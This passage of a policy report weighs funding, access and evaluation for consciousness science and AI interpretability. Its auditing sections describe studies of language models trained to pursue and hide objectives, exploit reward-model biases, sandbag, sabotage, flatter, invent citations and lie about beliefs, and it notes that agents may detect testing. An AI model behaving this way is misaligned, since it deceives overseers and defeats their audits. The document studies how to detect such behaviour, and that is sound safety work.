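With the NDIF-style access that Bau and colleagues propose, a company could limit how much data researchers take out of its computers. It would have reason to, because a competitor who collected a model's activations for millions of prompts could use them to train an imitation. For example, a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer at each token would produce 2 megabytes of activations per token, or 2 gigabytes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

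For most experiments, researchers need to download far less than that. A researcher could train a probe on the company's computers and download only the finished probe, which would be about 20 kilobytes for one layer of this model. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day would therefore allow a great deal of research while making large-scale copying impractical. It would not stop a researcher from learning a trade secret, or from finding which activations to suppress to make the model help with a crime. The company would have to keep records of the experiments, and the researchers would have to accept that.

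Researchers would also need lasting access, because if a company withdrew a model two months after a critical paper, nobody could check the paper's results. The agreement could require the company to keep each version available for, say, two years, even after it stops selling that version. Someone outside the company would also have to decide who gets access. Bau and colleagues ask for a "stable and neutral access structure", mainly to protect businesses that build on the service, but scientists who criticise a company need that protection at least as much.

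Companies have little reason to give outside researchers access to their models voluntarily. They would gain free research and perhaps some public trust but lose control over what people learn about their products. NSF can pay for the computers, but it can't make a company connect its models to them. A government department that buys AI systems has more power, because it can make that access a condition of the contract.

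### Which agency should be in charge

No agency is a good host for everything in either field.

| Host | Consciousness science | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency | Works with hospitals and patients. Likely to neglect machines and theories with no medical use. | Has a reason to study medical AI, but little else. |
| Science agency | Can fund theory and experiments on healthy people. Has less contact with patients. | Already supports NDIF and open research. Can't make companies share their models. |
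| Defence agency | May pay for work on brain injury or alertness. Some patients and foreign partners would stay away. | Has money, secure computers and buying power. Will favour military problems. |
| International body | Suits a field spread across many countries. Slow to set up. | Could be a neutral inspector if companies and governments let it in. |

For consciousness science, a health agency is the natural host for research on unresponsive patients. NIH's planned network would largely exclude machine consciousness. NSF could fund that research, along with tests of theories of consciousness on healthy volunteers. Splitting the work would also prevent a budget cut at one agency from stopping all of it.

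For interpretability, NSF has the experience and could afford a programme. NSF's *Super Intelligence* says the agency invests over $700 million a year in AI research, so $20 million for interpretability would be less than 3% of that. But the agency is in a weak position. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* reports that it has cancelled or suspended roughly 1,400 grants since early 2025, and that the number of new grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800 in a year. In April 2026 the government dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees NSF. The Senate had not yet confirmed a new director when Physics World (2026) described the dismissals.

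R&D World also reports that the administration wants to move AI research towards applied work at the energy and defence departments. Defence may therefore become the only large source of money for interpretability research, but a defence agency would have little reason to study whether a chatbot manipulates lonely people. The best arrangement would probably be for NSF to run the shared tools and access, while the defence agencies pay for research on their own systems. If defence money had to cover everything, reserving a fixed share for questions with no military use would keep some basic research going.

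An international body would be most useful for consciousness science, because American rules exclude many of the people who do it. X-Labs teams must work inside the United States, and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not hold senior positions, but Cogitate recorded some of its participants at Peking University. Such restrictions do little for security in a study where people look at faces, although governments have good security reasons to control who works on advanced AI.

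The usual model for such a body is CERN, whose member countries signed its founding convention in 1953 and whose first accelerator started in 1957. A four-year delay would harm interpretability more than consciousness research, because companies replace their models quickly. Governments could move faster by agreeing to recognise each other's access schemes, so that the group in Brussels could use NDIF without first finding an American partner.

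### Who may publish

CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available. Defence agencies, by contrast, sometimes require researchers to get approval before they publish. In the United States, a 1985 presidential directive limited this by making it policy that basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies it. However, it can be difficult to decide what counts as basic. A paper on how language models store facts clearly counts, but one showing which activations make a military model ignore its instructions may not, even if the experiment is almost the same.

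Uncertainty about what researchers may publish would hurt students most, since a doctoral student who cannot publish has little to show an employer. Agencies could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in each award which results researchers may publish without asking. For security flaws, they could borrow a practice from software, where researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a problem before they reveal it. This would give the company time for repairs but no veto over publication. A similar delay would be less useful for a discovery about which processes produce experience, because nobody could fix the problems it raised in 90 days. Decisions about what to withhold would instead have to follow the research ethics principles discussed earlier.

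Owners can restrict how others use published results. AI Forge expects its teams to release their work under open licences. X-Labs teams own their inventions and may license them, though NSF asks them to plan for wide access. If an X-Lab developed a better test of awareness for unresponsive patients and charged $2,000 per use, some hospitals would not buy it, and other scientists would find it expensive to check. A public funder should insist on an open licence for any tool whose main purpose is to let people check claims about minds or machines.

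## How the payoff could be judged

A government that funds either field will have to decide after a few years whether to continue. Papers and citations are the easiest results to count, but both can increase without progress on the main question. If a programme pays for 50 new consciousness researchers who each publish three papers a year, and each paper cites 40 others, the field gains 150 papers and 6,000 citations a year whether or not anybody learns which theory is right. Critics also cite the theories they attack, so a long dispute can make a theory look influential.

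A better measure depends on an outcome that researchers can't produce just by publishing more. In interpretability, one group can plant a fault in a model and see whether another group finds it. Consciousness researchers have no equivalent test, so they need substitutes, all of which can mislead.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the experimenters first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most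 of these biases, and finally to hide the objective when questioned.

The teams did not know what they were looking for. Three had the model's parameters and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts, as a customer would. The first three found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

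This shows that access to a model can matter a great deal, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. As described earlier, AI agents investigating a similar model often found the answer with a text search of that data. A cleaner experiment would divide teams into four groups, giving them only the model's parameters, only the data, both, or neither. With five teams in each group, it would need 20 teams, and none could take part twice because they would already know the answer.

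Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

Even a careful copy of a test can be harder or easier than the original. Sheshadri and colleagues trained an open model in much the same way as Anthropic's, and it exploited five biases they had left out of the later training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective. But two unusual ways of prompting almost never worked on the copy, although they had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model.

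### Many faults and some false alarms

Comparing tools requires more than one planted objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and inventing citations, in four ways each, producing 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was correct.

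The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI system write many varied passages for the model to continue, which didn't require looking inside the model. On the easiest models, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had tougher training to conceal, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

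The success rate also depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A programme could therefore more than double its score by testing on easier models, without improving any tool. To prevent this, the funder should fix the mix of models in advance and pay an independent group to make them.

The agent's skill also affects the scores. It did not use one of its tools in two-thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. A low score may therefore mean that the tool is poor or that the agent did not use it well.

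Some tests also include harmless models, to count false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder, blinded exercise with harmless decoys, in which a single team classified one of five models correctly, and two of five after it gained more access.

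Finding a fault is also easier than finding the mechanism behind it. Benchmarks for locating mechanisms can use small networks whose workings are known in advance. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 parts of a network, and a method selects 25 parts, of which 15 are correct. It has found 75% of the mechanism, but 40% of the parts it selected are wrong. A benchmark should report both figures, because a method that selected every part of the network would include the whole mechanism without explaining anything. For large trained models, nobody knows the correct parts. Researchers can disable everything a method leaves out and check whether the behaviour persists, but several different sets of parts might pass that test.

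### A blinded contest on lying

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported a contest in 2026 to detect lies by language models. The organisers asked in *Red Team* (Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs) how much more a detector can learn with access to a model's internals than without it. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when nobody was pressing it to lie.

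According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams prepared the data, and other teams built detectors that the organisers would score on examples the builders had never seen. Schmidt Sciences wanted the contest blinded so that the builders would have to show their tools could reveal deception they did not know about in advance (Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*).

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI was one of 19 teams that submitted detectors. Its *Aletheia retrospective* (2026) reports practice scores of 0.926 without access to internals and 0.945 with it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Another team overtook it on the last day, with scores of about 0.95 and 0.97. Access to internals added only about 0.02 for either team. The final ranking depended on hidden data, where the difference could be larger or smaller.

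The practice data had weaknesses that a larger programme should avoid. A simple method supplied by the organisers, in which a second AI model read the conversation, scored 0.961 on one of the two sets but did little better than guessing on the other. The organisers of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026) allowed a two-week warm-up in which they could still refine the data. A public programme could do the same and drop any test that a simple method already passes.

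A detector can also score well without recognising lies. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a model reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them, saying that it did not know the answer. Nothing in the reply could show which denials were false, yet three AI judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76, probably because questions that one model can answer tend to be easy for another. The judges may only be good at estimating how hard a question is, and a funder could mistake their scores for evidence that they can recognise a lie.

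### From planted faults to natural ones

All these tests reward people for finding something that somebody put there, but developers most need to find faults that nobody intended. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unintended faults in models responding mostly to real users' prompts. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's open model Gemma misstated which numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

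The team then asked an AI predictor whether particular changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The predictor could read the original conversation and, in some trials, use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. Tools of all three kinds had helped auditors find planted faults, but none improved the predictions. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other.

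This is evidence that success on planted faults does not automatically carry over, though the two tasks differ. The predictor already had the full conversation, and the team did not let it experiment on the model because that could have revealed the answer. A tool that fails to predict the effect of an edit might still help an auditor find a hidden objective.

The way researchers plant a fault can also distort the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two published collections of models and found that training had often damaged their general abilities. Across 19 models in one collection, a simple tool for reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Training that damages a model may therefore make some tools look worse than they are. But narrow training can leave obvious traces in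 the activations, which would make tools look better than they are.

Planted lies raise a further problem, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may not believe otherwise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models used in this kind of research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 models that revealed a hidden belief in their written reasoning. One used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender.

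Three detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities had typical accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were told to lie. On the 13 trained models, accuracies fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. They point out that this approach is circular, because researchers need a way to detect lies before they can build a test for lie detectors. Interpretability researchers have less ground truth about what a model believes than about what it was trained to do.

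Auditors could test tools on natural faults by submitting a sealed list of predicted faults before a company releases a model. If they listed 30 faults, and users and developers found 40 over the next year, including 12 from the list, the auditors would have predicted 30% of the known faults. A second team without access to the model's internals would make its own list, and comparing the two teams' results would show what that access added. The organisers would have to give credit for predicted faults that the company fixed before release, and they could not count faults that nobody had found.

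DARPA warns that results from fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in real use, partly because capable agents may notice that they are being tested. But it plans to judge AI Forge partly by whether it creates a durable partnership between government and industry, which could last for many years without anyone finding a fault.

### Substitutes for ground truth about consciousness

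Better diagnosis of unresponsive patients is probably the most useful thing a consciousness programme could measure. Suppose doctors give a new test to 200 patients diagnosed as vegetative and follow them for a year. Of the 40 who pass, 20 regain the ability to communicate, compared with 16 of the 160 who fail. A family told that their relative had passed would know that the chance of recovery was 50% rather than 10%.

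The test might still have nothing to do with experience. It could be detecting a healthier brain, which makes recovery more likely whether or not the patient was aware on the day of the test. Doctors could also make the test look accurate by withdrawing treatment from patients who failed it. Withholding the results from doctors would prevent this, but would be hard to justify if a result suggested that a patient was aware and might be in pain.

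A funder could instead count the theories that researchers abandon under rules agreed beforehand. In Cogitate, the rules fixed what counted as a failed prediction, but nobody had to give up a theory. A stricter agreement might name a specific claim, such as that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts every detail of an experience, and set the number of failed predictions after which its supporters would drop it.

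The number of failed experiments required before supporters give up a claim greatly affects how often they abandon a true one. Suppose an experiment has a 20% chance of going against a true claim, because of poor equipment or a mistaken extra assumption, and a 70% chance of going against a false one. If supporters must give up after any failure in five experiments, they will abandon a true claim 67% of the time. If they give up only after three failures, they will abandon a true claim about 6% of the time and still reject a false one 84% of the time. This assumes that the experiments fail independently, which they would not if they all shared the same mistaken assumption.

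Supporters could also protect a theory by agreeing to drop only claims they never cared about. A programme that eliminated ten theories with one supporter each would look productive without helping to resolve the main dispute. Asking researchers at the start which claims they consider important, and counting only those, would be more informative.

A funder could also track disagreement among experts by asking the same 100 of them every two years how likely it is that a newborn baby, an octopus, a particular patient and a particular chatbot are conscious. If their answers moved closer together after a series of good experiments, the field might be making progress.

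But experts can agree for bad reasons. Suppose half of them give the chatbot a 90% chance of being conscious and half give it 10%. If the programme funds only the first group and the others leave the field, a new survey of the field will show complete agreement, although nobody has changed their mind. The funder should therefore keep surveying people who leave and include some who never received its money. Even then, the experts might all come to agree on a view that is fashionable but wrong.

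Forecasts of experiments would be harder to distort in this way, because they can be checked against the results. Before each study, supporters of every theory would give a probability for each possible result. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so an 80% forecast of something that happens scores 0.04, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Lower scores over the years would show that people were getting better at predicting what brains do, though not that anyone could predict what a patient or a machine experiences. Forecasters could also improve their scores by choosing experiments with obvious results.

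### An illustration of speed-up

These measures could show whether a field is advancing, but a government also needs some idea of how much sooner money would bring an answer. The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a problem would take 20 years at present spending, and the speed of research rises as spending to the power *a*. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot be hurried, the time needed at *m* times the spending is

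years = 20 × (f + (1 − f) / mᵃ)

With ten times the money and *a* = 0.4, research goes about 2.5 times as fast, and the problem takes about 8 years instead of 20. If half the work cannot be hurried, that half still takes 10 years and the rest takes 4, for a total of 14. For example, researchers cannot hurry patients' recoveries, and they can design some experiments only after seeing the results of earlier ones.

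| Power *a* | Speed with ten times the money | Years if all the work can be hurried | Years if a quarter cannot | Years if half cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 12.6 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 8.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 5.0 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

The share of work that cannot be hurried can matter more than the power. If half the work cannot be hurried, no amount of money can bring the answer in less than 10 years. This share is probably smaller in interpretability than in consciousness science, where experiments take much longer.

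The faster programme also costs more in total. At ten times the annual budget, 8 years of research cost as much as 80 years at the present rate, which is four times the original 20-year total. If half the work cannot be sped up and the budget stays at the higher level throughout, the programme costs seven times the original total. Doubling the budget, with *a* = 0.4 and no fixed share, would cut the time to about 15 years and raise the total cost by about half. A government that is unsure how much extra money would help could start by doubling the budget.

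Nobody has measured *a* for either field, and studies that compare grants with papers can't supply it. The calculation also assumes that present methods would eventually solve the problem. If consciousness science needs an idea that nobody has had, the true starting figure could be 20 years or 200.

### What would have happened anyway

The illustration also assumes that spending would otherwise stay the same, which is unlikely in interpretability. Suppose AI companies were going to raise total spending to five times its present level. With *a* = 0.4 and no fixed share, they would reach the answer in about 10.5 years without public money. If public money then raised the total to ten times the present level, it would save about 2.5 years, not 12. To estimate additionality, a funder must therefore compare the result with what would have happened without its money.

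The funder could compare teams that narrowly won funding with teams that narrowly missed it. If the pass mark is 70, a team that scored 71 is probably much like one that scored 69, so a later difference between them is more likely to be due to the grant. A lottery among the proposals near the pass mark would make the comparison fairer. The funder would also have to pay the rejected teams a small fee to take the same blinded tests as the funded teams, because otherwise it could compare only their publications.

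The small number of teams would be a serious problem. If five of ten funded teams found a hidden fault and three of ten rejected teams did, the difference could easily be luck. To reliably detect a true difference of that size, the funder would need about 90 teams in each group, far more than AI Forge is likely to support in a year. The funder could get more information about each team by testing it on many models, but this would not remove the differences between teams.

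Sharing also makes the payoff harder to judge. If the funded teams release a good tool under an open licence, the rejected teams can use it too. Both groups then improve and the gap between them shrinks, so comparing them may show no benefit even if the programme was very successful.

Choosing among research questions instead of teams would reduce this problem. A funder could publish 40 questions it considers equally important, pick 20 at random, and pay for work on those. Five years later, independent judges who did not know which questions had been funded would decide which of the 40 had been answered, and the funder could compare the two groups. The judges would also count answers from companies and unfunded universities. The comparison would work less well if a tool built for a funded question also helped to answer unfunded ones.

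Staggered awards are easier to defend to applicants, because every chosen team eventually gets its money. For example, an agency could select 20 teams and draw lots to decide which ten start in 2028 and which ten start in 2030. Comparing the two groups during the two-year gap would show whether early funding produced better tools. The comparison would be less useful for consciousness research, where few large studies would finish in time. Some waiting teams might also postpone work they would otherwise have done, which would make the programme look better than it was.

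### Deciding in advance when to stop

Schmidt Sciences is already funding interpretability in stages. In its 2026 pilot, it offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. It wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's weights, and it said that signs of "meaningful progress" might lead to a much larger investment (Schmidt Sciences). Starting with a small pilot is sensible, but the announcement does not define meaningful progress, so a manager who wants to continue the programme could nearly always claim to have found some.

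A public programme should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Suppose the best method without access to internals finds 40% of hidden faults, and the government wants to expand only tools that find at least 60%. If it tests a tool on 20 models and requires ten successes, a tool that finds 60% of faults will pass about 87% of the time, but one that finds only 40% will also pass about 24% of the time. With 100 models and a pass mark of 50, the chances are about 98% and 3%. The larger test is worth paying for if the decision involves tens of millions of dollars. The programme should also set a limit on false alarms and include at least some natural faults in the test.

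Consciousness programmes need earlier checks, because their main results may take most of a decade. After one year, a funder could ask whether the supporters of each theory had named a result that would make them drop an important claim. If they had not, the funder could cancel the joint experiment before the laboratories recruited participants. After three years, it could check whether the laboratories had collected usable data. Only later could it check whether any claims had failed.

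People whose salaries depend on the programme should not decide whether it has passed. The Human Brain Project changed course only after hundreds of outside scientists protested. A future programme could give an outside panel the power to judge it from the start. The panel might sometimes need to change a rule because the science has changed, but it should do so only before the relevant results are known.

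Managers will also find reasons to keep a failed project going if cancelling it would leave doctoral students without an income. A programme could reserve enough money for each student to finish a thesis and for engineers to publish usable code and data. On a project that costs $2 million a year, setting aside $300,000 for this would cost much less than another year of work that had already failed its test.
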